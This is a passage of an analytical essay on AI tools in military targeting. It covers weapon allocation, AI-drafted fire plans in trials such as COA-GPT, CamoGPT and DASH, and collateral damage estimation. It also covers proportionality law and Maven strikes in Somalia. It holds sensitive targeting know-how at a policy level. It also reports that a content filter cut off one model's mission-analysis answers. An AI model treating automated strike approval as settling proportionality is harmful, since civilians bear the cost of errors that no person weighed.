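An enemy can also learn to predict the plans. If the software always chooses the shortest safe corridor, the defenders will eventually put a missile launcher underneath it. An air planner may therefore want the software to vary its routes, even if that makes some plans slightly worse by the software's own measure. Mammadov and colleagues mention a version of the assignment problem that treats missile defence as a game, in which the defender positions batteries according to what the attacker is likely to do.

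The parcel comparison therefore works well for an air force's own side of the plan, such as tankers, crews, radio frequencies and take-off times. An air force can know these facts, though at present it often doesn't have them in one place. In an example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, striking a target requires four missiles of a particular type, and a squadron has two aircraft that can carry two each and two pilots to fly them. The software still cannot determine whether those pilots are qualified to fire that missile unless somebody has entered the information or telephones the squadron. An optimiser using old data could produce a schedule that nobody can fly.

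The software's schedule depends on estimates about the enemy, which experienced people should be able to see and change. Planners could have the software produce several schedules under different assumptions about the air defences, then choose one that does reasonably well under all of them.

Researchers have worked on such tools for some time. In the master's thesis *Strike Package-Target Pairing*, McLemore, a US naval officer, applied optimisation to matching groups of strike aircraft with targets in real time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list newer Air Force planning tools and believe only one of them, KRADOS, is connected to live data in working air operations centres.

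### Does weaponeering still need experienced people?

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco support their claim about allocation with commercial examples, but they cite no test for their view that AI tools are unlikely to do weaponeering reliably. Weaponeering seems quite well suited to machines. Estimating damage from the target's construction and the weapon's accuracy, reliability and effects is mostly prediction, and computers have done similar calculations since the days of firing tables.

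There are still good reasons to keep experts involved. Somebody has to decide what counts as success. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco distinguish between making a building temporarily unusable, making it permanently unusable and destroying its contents, and each may call for different weapons. The file may also lack detail on the roof, the basement or the contents. An experienced weaponeer may notice that a supposed warehouse has the ventilation of an underground bunker and ask for another image. Software could learn to do the same, but its training data will contain few unusual buildings.

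An error here can also make the allocation that follows worse. In the earlier example, with the command post worth 6, suppose the optimiser uses 0.8 for A's chance of destroying the depot when the real chance is 0.5. Its arithmetic is correct, but the plan it chooses leaves 8, while swapping the two weapons would leave 7.4.

Software could match routine targets to the squadrons' general-purpose sorties for a person to accept, and send targets with unusual construction, missing information or special requirements to a weaponeer. The claim that weaponeering needs experienced people is convincing for the targets sent to a weaponeer, but much less so for routine ones.

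An air force could compare software with weaponeers by having each assess the same past targets separately, then checking both sets of assessments against what the strikes achieved. Physical damage would be fairly easy to score, but it is often harder to establish whether a building stayed out of use for a week. Where nobody recorded that, the weaponeers have also had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

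## Drafting fire plans with AI tools

To turn a list that pairs each target with a weapon into a plan, the staff have to decide what happens first, which drone watches each target, when the guns need more ammunition and how the firing fits the movement of their own troops. They usually draft several possible plans, called courses of action, for the commander to compare, and then turn the chosen one into orders.

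### From guidance to a course of action

For the river battle, planners might give an AI tool the commander's guidance, a map of likely enemy positions, the list of priority targets, the schedule of drone flights, the ammunition forecast and the plan for moving friendly troops. The tool picks out the tasks, limits and deadlines in these documents. For each target, it looks for a sensor that can observe it and a battery that can reach it, then puts the strikes in order and adds up the ammunition they require. It repeats this with a different emphasis to produce an alternative plan.

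Suppose the brigade has 60 rockets. One course of action fires 36 at the enemy's guns and then 30 at the lorries carrying bridge sections, so it needs a resupply of at least six rockets in between. Another hits the lorries first, at 1 a.m., but no drone is due over them until 3 a.m. Anyone who checks the plan against the ammunition forecast and the drone schedule can see these problems, but a staff in a hurry may miss them.

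Older planning software searches for a valid plan or builds a schedule, but someone must first write down every permitted action, when a unit may take it and what it changes. Within those rules, the software can guarantee that a plan is valid, and sometimes that no better one exists. A language model works directly from the commander's written guidance and can add steps nobody wrote down, such as moving a battery after it fires to avoid return fire. It may also send one battery to two places at once, because it has no built-in check against this.

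Earlier language models failed at even simple planning puzzles. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave newer models 360 fresh tasks based on an international planning competition and checked the answers with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini's performance fell when the researchers hid the meaning of the names in the tasks, which suggests that it relies partly on what words usually imply. This could cause errors in a fire plan, because a model that reads "bridge" may assume lorries can cross it, even if one document gives a weight limit.

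A fire planning tool could use the same kind of check. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents draft plans, a program checks them against hard limits, and a simulation runs them against an opponent. In simulation, mission success was 19.4 per cent better than with a plan that a model wrote in one step, but this result depends on how realistic the simulated enemy is.

### COA-GPT

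*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes one of the first military planning tools built on a language model. The two US Army researchers gave GPT-4 extracts from doctrine and had it plan an attack across a river in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The model gave each unit a single order at the start, to advance to a point or attack a particular enemy unit. A person could then comment on the plan in ordinary English, and the model would revise it.

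The best version scored on average 3.4 per cent below a human expert, but its plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. The expert had the advantage of being able to change orders throughout the game, but other conditions favoured the software. The enemy mostly stayed in fixed positions, and the human comments, identical for every plan, included an instruction to split the force and attack both enemy artillery units, which is a large part of a plan in itself. The score also gave equal weight to friendly units lost and enemy units destroyed, so a commander who valued friendly units more highly would have rated these plans lower.

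The Army still uses COA-GPT for research, with newer components. In July 2026 it took the tool to Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experiment, where leaders could direct the AI by drawing on a shared map. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* says the tool could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no results on how good the plans were. After the exercise, the Army declared its new command system, which runs AI applications, ready for wider use. Army Times' *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* reports that one division commander called it "functional but not optimized". Both assessments cover the whole system and show little about the quality of its plans.

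### The CamoGPT pilot

The trial closest to real fire planning took place in May 2025, when the 41st Field Artillery Brigade, a US unit based in Germany, tested a language model called CamoGPT on the military's secret network. Maxwell, Roger and Davis, three officers including the brigade's commander, describe the trial in *AI in Corps Targeting*. Over five days, following the air tasking cycle, the brigade compared the model's plans with those of its own staff. The test covered only lethal fire from the ground at ground targets.

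Planners supplied the same kinds of documents as in the river example. In under five minutes, CamoGPT produced several courses of action, each with ranked targets, an order of strikes, the surveillance it depended on and a resupply forecast. The plans revealed gaps in surveillance, flaws in the sequence of fire and points where supplies would run low, all of which a hurried staff might have missed.

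The tool could not analyse terrain or interpret the commander's intent. It was also weak on deception and on coordinating fire with troop movements, and it handled badly structured documents poorly. The last weakness removes some of its advantage over older software, because much of a language model's appeal is that staff can give it documents without reformatting them. Because the tool could not analyse terrain, a plan described as "viable" may have the right number of rockets but place the launchers in a marsh. Maxwell and colleagues judged the plans from their own pilot, so their favourable findings need independent confirmation.

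They planned a larger test that autumn at Avenger Triad, a command-post exercise, adding electronic warfare and links to AFATDS and the prioritised target list. The exercise ran from 22 October to 2 November 2025 and practised deliberate targeting. The brigade took part, according to the U.S. Army's *Avenger Triad ’25*. *AI on the Frontline* (Blanco, 2026) shows that the brigade used an AI targeting system again at Fort Knox in March 2026. No figures on AI-drafted plans appear to have been published from either exercise.

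### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more numbers. Since April 2025 it has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and an Air Force team build tools alongside the battle managers who will use them, then the organisers compare crews with and without the tools. These crews work on a timescale of minutes in a battle already under way, which is closer to dynamic targeting than to the three-day air cycle.

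In summer 2025, DASH-2 set the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. A Space Force general told reporters that an algorithm took roughly eight seconds to produce ten options, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general also warned that not all of the algorithm's options were viable. One kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky was cloudy.

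The official account is *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, by Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's, and reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. At the 70 per cent rate, 90 of every 300 options would be invalid, and an officer would need five hours to review all 300 at one minute each. Extra options help only if the software can also discard the bad ones and show the officer a few that really differ.

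DASH-3 followed in September with harder problems, such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. The organisers saw no invented facts in the tools' output. They could not fully simulate the weather, so staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This leaves some doubt about whether anyone had fixed the fault that sent infrared weapons into cloud.

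Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of guidance and weapons data, but the people forgot some of it. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the prose for its software beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan.

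These reservations weaken the comparison with people more than the machine's own result. Planners have to keep track of 20 pages of weapons data, and a tool that does this reliably is useful even to an expert. To test fairly whether the tool plans better than experts, a study would need experts working on familiar problems.

In May 2026 the Air Force connected three kinds of tool from different companies. The first proposed what to do about a target, the second chose the means, and the third added the tankers, jamming and other support. One captain reported that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking could do five or six in that time a week later (Henley 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Some of the gain may have come from a week's practice. Errors can also accumulate when tools are joined. If each of three tools is right nine times in ten,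 and one mistake anywhere spoils the plan, about 73 per cent of the plans will be sound. The Air Force has given no accuracy rate for this trial, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

The next DASH, in July, posed ambiguous problems with no perfect answer and changed the rules of engagement during play. That tests planning better, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* contains no performance figures either.

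### Writing orders from speech

The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division had a less favourable view of AI-drafted plans. After a year of working with AI tools, it took them to a realistic exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026, but did not use them to develop courses of action. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, explained that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*).

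Three of Bell's staff officers give a different reason in an article for the Modern War Institute. They think planning an attack or a defence takes imagination and a sense of acceptable risk, and the commander and staff should therefore do it themselves. Their plans officer never asked the AI for a course of action at Fort Polk, so the exercise is evidence of what an experienced brigade chose to do, but it produced no AI-drafted plans to compare with the staff's.

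The brigade did test AI for drafting plans. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the plans officer stood at a map with a headset and talked through a defence for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added detail. Software transcribed the discussion, and a language model rearranged the transcript into the Army's standard order format. The staff had a first draft 30 minutes later. They also used AI to extract tasks and deadlines from the division's order, to keep timelines consistent when the plan changed, and to suggest awkward questions, such as what happens to the fire plan if the main attack breaks through half an hour early.

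The brigade took about 23 hours to finish each of three full orders, which the officers consider much faster than most brigades. They report sending battalions a preliminary order within an hour of hearing from division, while Bell says it took under half an hour. Bell also says the battalions had their orders 72 hours in advance, which let them build extra obstacles and rehearse.

The drafts contained wrong unit names, map lines in reverse order, invented names for control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors. In a fire plan, a travel time that is off by half an hour could mean shells land after friendly troops have arrived, so somebody has to check the draft's locations against a map and verify its timings, as well as read it for sense.

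### Mission analysis

Before a US Army staff proposes any plan, it carries out mission analysis, studying the order it has received and working out what the problem is. In an experiment at the Command and General Staff College, which trains the Army's majors, 14 students did this in the usual way in about five hours. Two students with AI agents took two hours, including an hour to set the agents up, so the work took four person-hours instead of roughly 70. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) rates the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that relied heavily on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw.

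"Equivalent" is an odd measure because 100 per cent meant an exact match with the students' work, so the AI could lose marks for differing from the students even where it did better. The organisers preferred its problem and mission statements, but the score could not reflect that. The AI also left out risk assessments, an omission the organisers blamed on gaps in their own instructions.

A larger and more recent test is *MA-Bench*, by Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), mostly from the AI company Scale AI. They gave 20 language models deliberately incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents about ten invented crises, and asked for a mission analysis of each. Another model marked the answers against 1,257 specific requirements written by experts. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 62 per cent.

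Across the main group of models, answers met 58 per cent of the requirements stated outright in a single document, but only 33 per cent of those that called for a planning judgement. Most failures were omissions. In one case, the papers listed seven partner governments and the model wrote "willing regional partners", which is too vague for someone who has to arrange overflight permission. The models did worst at identifying what the commander would need to know and decide later. More reasoning effort did not reliably improve the answers. A content filter also cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's answers, all in two of the ten crises, and a headquarters would want to know about such a limit before a war.

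Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have people write analyses under the same conditions, so we don't know how a human staff would score. The result still casts doubt on Bell's explanation, or at least on its completeness, because the tasks mostly involved reading and reasoning, so terrain cannot be the models' only difficulty.

### Why the results differ

The trials asked for different things and judged them in different ways.

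| Trial | The AI's task | Who judged it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT | One order per unit in a game | Game score | A human expert playing live |
| CamoGPT | Plan surface-to-surface fire | The brigade's officers | The brigade's own plans |
| DASH-2 | Choose a weapon for a known target | The Air Force | Crews without AI |
| DASH-3 | Plan responses to set problems | The Air Force | Crews on unfamiliar problems |
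| 101st Airborne | Draft orders from the staff's plan | The brigade's officers | Usual pace of brigades |
| Staff college | Analyse a mission | The organisers | A briefing by 14 students |
| MA-Bench | Analyse a mission | A model using experts' requirements | No human answers |

How well a tool performs seems to depend most on how much of the problem has already been defined. In DASH-2, the target was known and the weapons were on a list. DASH-3 was more open, but documents still gave the commander's intent and each weapon's chance of success. In MA-Bench, much of the task was deciding what the problem was. A tool could therefore do very well in DASH-3 and poorly in MA-Bench without any contradiction.

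Henley does not explain how the Air Force's evaluators defined "viable", or whether they knew which plans came from machines. Four trained planners who marked the same MA-Bench answers agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An evaluator who looks for mistakes also tends to pass a plan whose only fault is leaving something out, which was the models' usual failure in MA-Bench.

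The 97 per cent in DASH-3 is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent appears to cover all the people. The top score among several tools tends to overstate that tool's true rate, because luck helps decide which tool comes first. If seven tools each had a true rate of 85 per cent and each wrote 30 plans, the best would score about 93 per cent on average. Luck of that size cannot explain a gap of 49 points, so the best tool probably did beat those crews on those problems. But a headquarters buying software also needs to know how the other tools did, and whether the same tool would come first again on new problems.

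In most of these trials, the organisation that ran the programme also judged it and announced the results. This affects what gets published, and the later trials, which set harder problems, have so far come with fewer figures. The published numbers may still be accurate, and many of the caveats about DASH-3 come from Ohlund. A more convincing trial would give experienced staffs and several tools the same fire planning problems, hide the source of each plan from the judges, and publish every tool's score.

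### What a staff loses by not drafting

Planners who build a plan themselves also know which alternatives they rejected and why. If the enemy appears at a different bridge, a planner who worked through the ammunition figures knows at once whether the guns can switch targets. One who only approved a finished draft may have to work it out from the beginning or ask the tool again, which requires a working network. The 101st Airborne officers recommend rehearsing without the tools for that reason.

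Drafting also makes people from different sections talk to each other. War on the Rocks describes an operational planning team as bringing together operations, intelligence, logistics, communications and other staff so that the plan reflects all their perspectives. A planner who remembers that the commander wants to use the railway siding next week can mention it while the plan is still a rough draft. Staff have less reason to meet when an AI tool produces a polished draft in five minutes.

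Officers' skills may also fade. An article in Small Wars Journal acknowledges this risk but argues that AI frees officers from routine work for harder thinking. That is plausible for copying tasks out of a division's order but less convincing for planning itself, where the ironies of automation still apply. An experiment lasting a few hours cannot settle the question. The Army researchers working on COA-GPT intend to study which skills planners will need.

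Planners can keep much of the benefit of drafting when they use AI tools. In the 101st's method, people compose the plan aloud and the machine writes it up. Another staff college group used Claude to weigh 40 incoming reports and estimate which of five plans the enemy was following. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) recounts that the students gave more weight than Claude did to heavy bridging equipment on one route. They kept Claude's estimate as a contrary opinion and continued to argue with it, which made them work out their own reasons.

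A fire support staff could do something similar by sketching one course of action before reading the AI tool's, then comparing the two to find what each missed. The sketch might take an hour, which a staff on the 72-hour air cycle can usually spare, but there is no time for it when the target is a launcher that will drive away in ten minutes.

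## Estimating civilian harm and applying the law

A fire plan with enough rockets, a drone over every target and correct timings can still be unlawful. Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means attackers may aim only at enemy fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The fuel depot from the river battle qualifies while it supplies the armoured division. If the army leaves and a bus company takes over the depot, it no longer qualifies, even though it may look the same from the air.

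Proportionality allows an attack on a military objective to harm civilians if the expected harm is not what the Protocol calls "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a reckless strike may be unlawful even if it kills nobody. A commander can also be nearly certain that civilians will die and still attack lawfully, as the retired US Air Force general David Deptula told Defense Daily.

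Article 57 of the Protocol adds precautions for those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit. If several targets would give a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. For example, they should cut a pipeline in an empty field rather than burn the depot if either would stop the division's fuel just as surely. Software could help a great deal with choosing between targets, because it can search hundreds of alternatives.

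What counts as feasible also depends on the tools available. A staff that can compare every target with a recent image in ten minutes will find it hard to argue that it did not have time to do so.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. A treaty binds only its parties, but customary law, which comes from what states do because they believe the law requires it, also binds other states. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists distinction, proportionality and all the precautions above as customary law. The United States accepts most of that list but has denied that customary law includes the duty to choose the least dangerous of several similar targets.

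The Protocol presumes civilian use in cases of doubt. NATO's doctrine contains the same presumption, which the United States rejects. A 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual came closer to it. Under the revision, planners should presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective.

The legal standard for these decisions is what a "reasonable commander" would have decided with the information available at the time. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the United Nations war crimes tribunal thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian deaths against military advantage in the same way. It chose the commander's perspective, while accepting that commanders might disagree with each other. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation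 and Objectivisation*, says the standard is relatively subjective and leaves commanders, operators and soldiers considerable latitude.

### How staffs estimate the harm

Collateral damage estimation is the set procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian buildings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires senior US commanders to apply it when they evaluate proportionality. The current edition is classified, but the older one describes the inputs. One set of tables gives the distance at which each weapon's effects endanger people and buildings, and another gives the likely number of people in an area. Analysts also identify what stands nearby, partly from the no-strike list. Specialist agencies deal with unusual dangers, such as a toxic cloud from a chemical plant or a flood below a broken dam.

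The analysis has five levels. Level 1 is an initial check for anything civilian near the target. Level 2 is a general analysis for guided weapons, level 3 accounts for the particular weapon, and level 4 refines the result. Level 5 estimates casualties. Analysts go up a level only if they cannot yet rule out harm, so a depot in an empty desert may not need a casualty estimate.

In an invented example, a hostel for lorry drivers stands beside the depot's railway siding. The chosen bomb's effects would reach half of the hostel's 600 square metres of floor. The table gives five people per 100 square metres at night and one by day. If 40 per cent of the people within reach become casualties, the estimate is 300 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 6 casualties at night and 1.2 by day. Planners can then try to lower the estimate, perhaps by striking at noon, using a smaller bomb or aiming at the far end of the siding.

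The calculation is simple, but its result is only as accurate as the population figure. If families from the village have moved into the hostel and it holds 60 people instead of 30, the night estimate should be 12. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that the staff used historical census figures, which biased the estimates.

One of the worst errors of this kind happened in Mosul in March 2017, when a US aircraft dropped a single bomb on two Islamic State snipers in a building. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused it if he had known.

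The 2015 edition states that the analyst who estimates the damage is not primarily responsible for confirming the target's identity. The procedure predicts harm to civilians around the target, so if the target's file were as wrong as the one in Minab, the estimate would probably omit the children inside the school.

### When a strike goes to a higher authority

For years, US forces also set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". If a strike would probably kill more civilians than this, the officer in charge had to refer it to a higher authority, which could be the air operations centre's commander, the combatant commander, the Secretary of Defense or the President.

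The idea of a numerical limit on expected civilian deaths goes back to the first night of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. An armed Predator drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer in Florida stopped the shot because nobody could prove that the four people nearby were bodyguards. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who headed the drone operations cell that night, told Defense Daily that commanders afterwards wanted a number to settle such arguments in advance. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Israeli forces reportedly used similar limits with their Lavender software in Gaza.

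The Pentagon dropped the numerical limits in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Gersten's experience partly supports that. During the war against Islamic State, he sometimes telephoned the head of Central Command at night for permission to go as high as 15, and was told each time to do what he thought best. A limit does little to restrain strikes if superiors always waive it, though having to make the call may have deterred officers from requesting doubtful ones. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, saw strong evidence that lower limits led to less civilian harm. Deptula objected that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives the enemy time to commit atrocities.

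Both could be right, because the limit was a policy about who decides, not a definition of "excessive". A strike below it could still be unlawful if it achieved almost nothing, and a strike above it could be lawful.

### The case against delegating proportionality

Suppose the software estimates that bombing the depot at night would cause six civilian casualties and delay the armoured division by nine hours. Both figures are predictions, but deciding whether six casualties are excessive for a nine-hour delay requires judgement, and the law gives no formula for weighing one against the other.

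The argument that a machine must not make this decision runs roughly as follows.

1. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
2. Harm and advantage have no common unit, so calling the harm excessive is a value judgement about a particular attack in its circumstances.
3. The law gives that judgement to the people who plan or decide on the attack, and holds them responsible for it.
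4. A machine can output the word "proportionate", but cannot bear responsibility for a judgement.
5. A commander who lets the output through without forming a view has therefore left a legal duty undone, even if the output was right.

The first premise is plainly the law, and the third follows closely from the wording of Article 57. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a 2019 ICRC position paper, takes the same view, arguing that the law's obligations fall on people, who cannot transfer them to a machine. The ICRC does not object to software that informs a decision, and accepts that it may help people comply with the law and reduce the risk to civilians. But it wants people to keep control and judgement in decisions with serious consequences for human life. Since 2021 it has also asked states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target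 people.

One could challenge the second premise by training a model on thousands of past decisions. The model might predict quite accurately what commanders would accept, but it would learn from unlawful approvals as well as lawful ones. If commanders grew more tolerant of civilian deaths during a long war, the model's predictions would come to reflect that tolerance.

The step to the conclusion is weak because it assumes that somebody must form a view of each attack shortly before it happens. Commanders already decide some things in advance. A commander could rule that no strike on a fuel site may go ahead if the estimate of civilian harm is above zero, and let software apply the rule. Because the software would only block strikes, it could not by itself cause an excessive attack, but friendly troops who needed a blocked strike might die.

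A rule that approves strikes is much harder to defend. Suppose the commander accepts up to five civilian deaths for any rocket launcher. One launcher is about to fire on a crowded crossing point, while another has no rockets and a broken axle. Destroying the second offers far less military advantage, but the software would approve both strikes unless whoever wrote the rule had anticipated such differences.

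Approving only strikes with an estimate of zero civilian deaths can still allow many deaths, because the estimates may be rounded. If each of 1,000 strikes has a 2 per cent chance of killing ten civilians, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 per strike, which rounds to zero, but about 200 over the campaign. The software would have approved every strike without any person considering whether destroying the depots and launchers justified 200 deaths.

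So the argument succeeds against software that approves strikes where civilians may be at risk, but not against software that refuses strikes automatically or estimates the harm for a person to weigh.

### Could machines reduce the harm?

Supporters of automation can reply that people make these judgements badly. Tired officers work from old census tables, and two commanders given the same facts may decide differently. Software could update the population estimate every hour and apply the commander's limits consistently, day or night. Garlasco was helping a US university develop tools that use mobile phone data to show when people are near a target. Such tools might have shown that the hostel was full.

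This is a good argument for automating the estimates, provided somebody checks them against what happened, but Defense Daily found little sign of such checks. Garlasco said US investigators had stopped visiting strike sites in 2015, so nobody compared the predicted deaths with the actual ones. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally impractical to measure how well a particular estimation tool reduced civilian casualties, because so many other factors affect them.

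Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed, and the case for measurement is convincing. If the software predicted 40 deaths over 200 strikes and investigators found 90, its estimates are too low, whatever caused each death. Defense Daily also reports an argument that should appeal to commanders. If the estimates are too high, correcting them would allow strikes that forces now avoid unnecessarily.

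Consistency also has a drawback, because software that uses an outdated table gets every estimate wrong, whereas if one analyst in ten used that table, only a tenth of the estimates would be wrong. An error that affects every estimate is easier to find and correct, provided somebody is looking for it.

### Is AI changing the law?

While most legal writing covers how the law applies to military AI, Vestner considers how AI affects the law, and expects the law to become more mechanical and more objective. Terms such as "excessive", "feasible" and "doubt" are vague, and the reasonable commander standard leaves room for disagreement. But software needs parameters, so somebody building a targeting system has to turn a qualitative judgement into a quantity, such as the confidence score below which an object counts as doubtful. Vestner argues that as armed forces adopt these systems, the law itself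 evolves towards such precise standards.

The effect on practice is easy to believe because an earlier technology had a similar one. Gersten attributes the casualty cut-off values mainly to drones. Once lawyers and senior officers could watch a target on a screen, they joined a discussion that had been the commander's, and they wanted a numerical limit on casualties.

But that episode also counts against the larger claim. The United States used its numbers for well over a decade, changed them as policy changed, and then abandoned them. The legal meaning of "excessive" was the same afterwards as before. A threshold in a program is likewise one force's choice about what to do. It could become law if many states adopted similar thresholds because they believed the law required them, but that is unlikely while they keep the thresholds secret.

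A more immediate risk is that staff will treat the threshold as if it were the law. An officer who sees a green light beside "proportionality" may assume the legal question is settled, when the software has only compared an estimate with a number someone entered months earlier.

### Maven in Somalia

Advocates of AI targeting often say that it will spare civilians. In November 2026, Shabibi published an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept that is one of the few attempts to test this claim against a long record of strikes. It covers counter-terrorism raids and drone strikes in Somalia, a different kind of war from the river battle.

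Project Maven's software arrived at Baledogle, a Somali air base used by US special forces, in December 2017. Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, compared the two years before the software arrived with the two years after, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
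|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths came from the rise in that rate to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but only about nine strikes harmed civilians in the first period, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

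Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The new policy relaxed the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the US military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the number of deaths, or both.

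Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, because that is classified. Some strikes may not have used it even where it was available, since special operators in Somalia reportedly disconnected the early software because of its errors. The Intercept considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

The comparison therefore cannot show that Maven killed more civilians, but it does support Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence that AI reduced the harm in Somalia. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. That may be true of the present system, which is far more capable than the 2017 version, but the company's reply as reported contains no figures. The Pentagon could use its own records to test the claim by comparing strikes with and without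 AI under the same rules of engagement.

### The civilian-harm programme and its cuts

The Pentagon had been setting up an organisation that could have kept such records. In August 2021, a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives, seven of them children. A year later the Pentagon adopted a 133-action Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on it. Before an operation, they were to map where civilians lived and moved, and to update the no-strike list. Afterwards they were to assess reports of harm and use the lessons in training.

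The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that seven of the plan's eleven objectives were mostly complete by February 2025 and the other four partly complete. The programme had created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Army had revived a school for "red teams", which challenge a plan's assumptions to prevent mistaken identifications. The special operations command had introduced training on cognitive bias. The programme also had management failures from the start. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024.

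Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the programme was at odds with "maximum lethality". Other critics argued that the law of war and the targeting process already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. In early 2025, Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that nine chose the smallest cut and two refused all three options. Central Command warned that cutting back would increase the risk of misidentifying targets and make lethal operations less efficient.

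The cuts went ahead without any announced decision. Former staff told ProPublica that around 90 per cent of the programme was gone by March 2026. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the military refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine. Officials told Turse that those nine may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

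Federal law still requires both the centre and a policy on civilian casualties, and the inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with that policy. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) describes a hearing at which the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll that the Army was breaking the law. Driscoll replied that some of the disruption came from restructuring. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's request to Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law that requires the centre.

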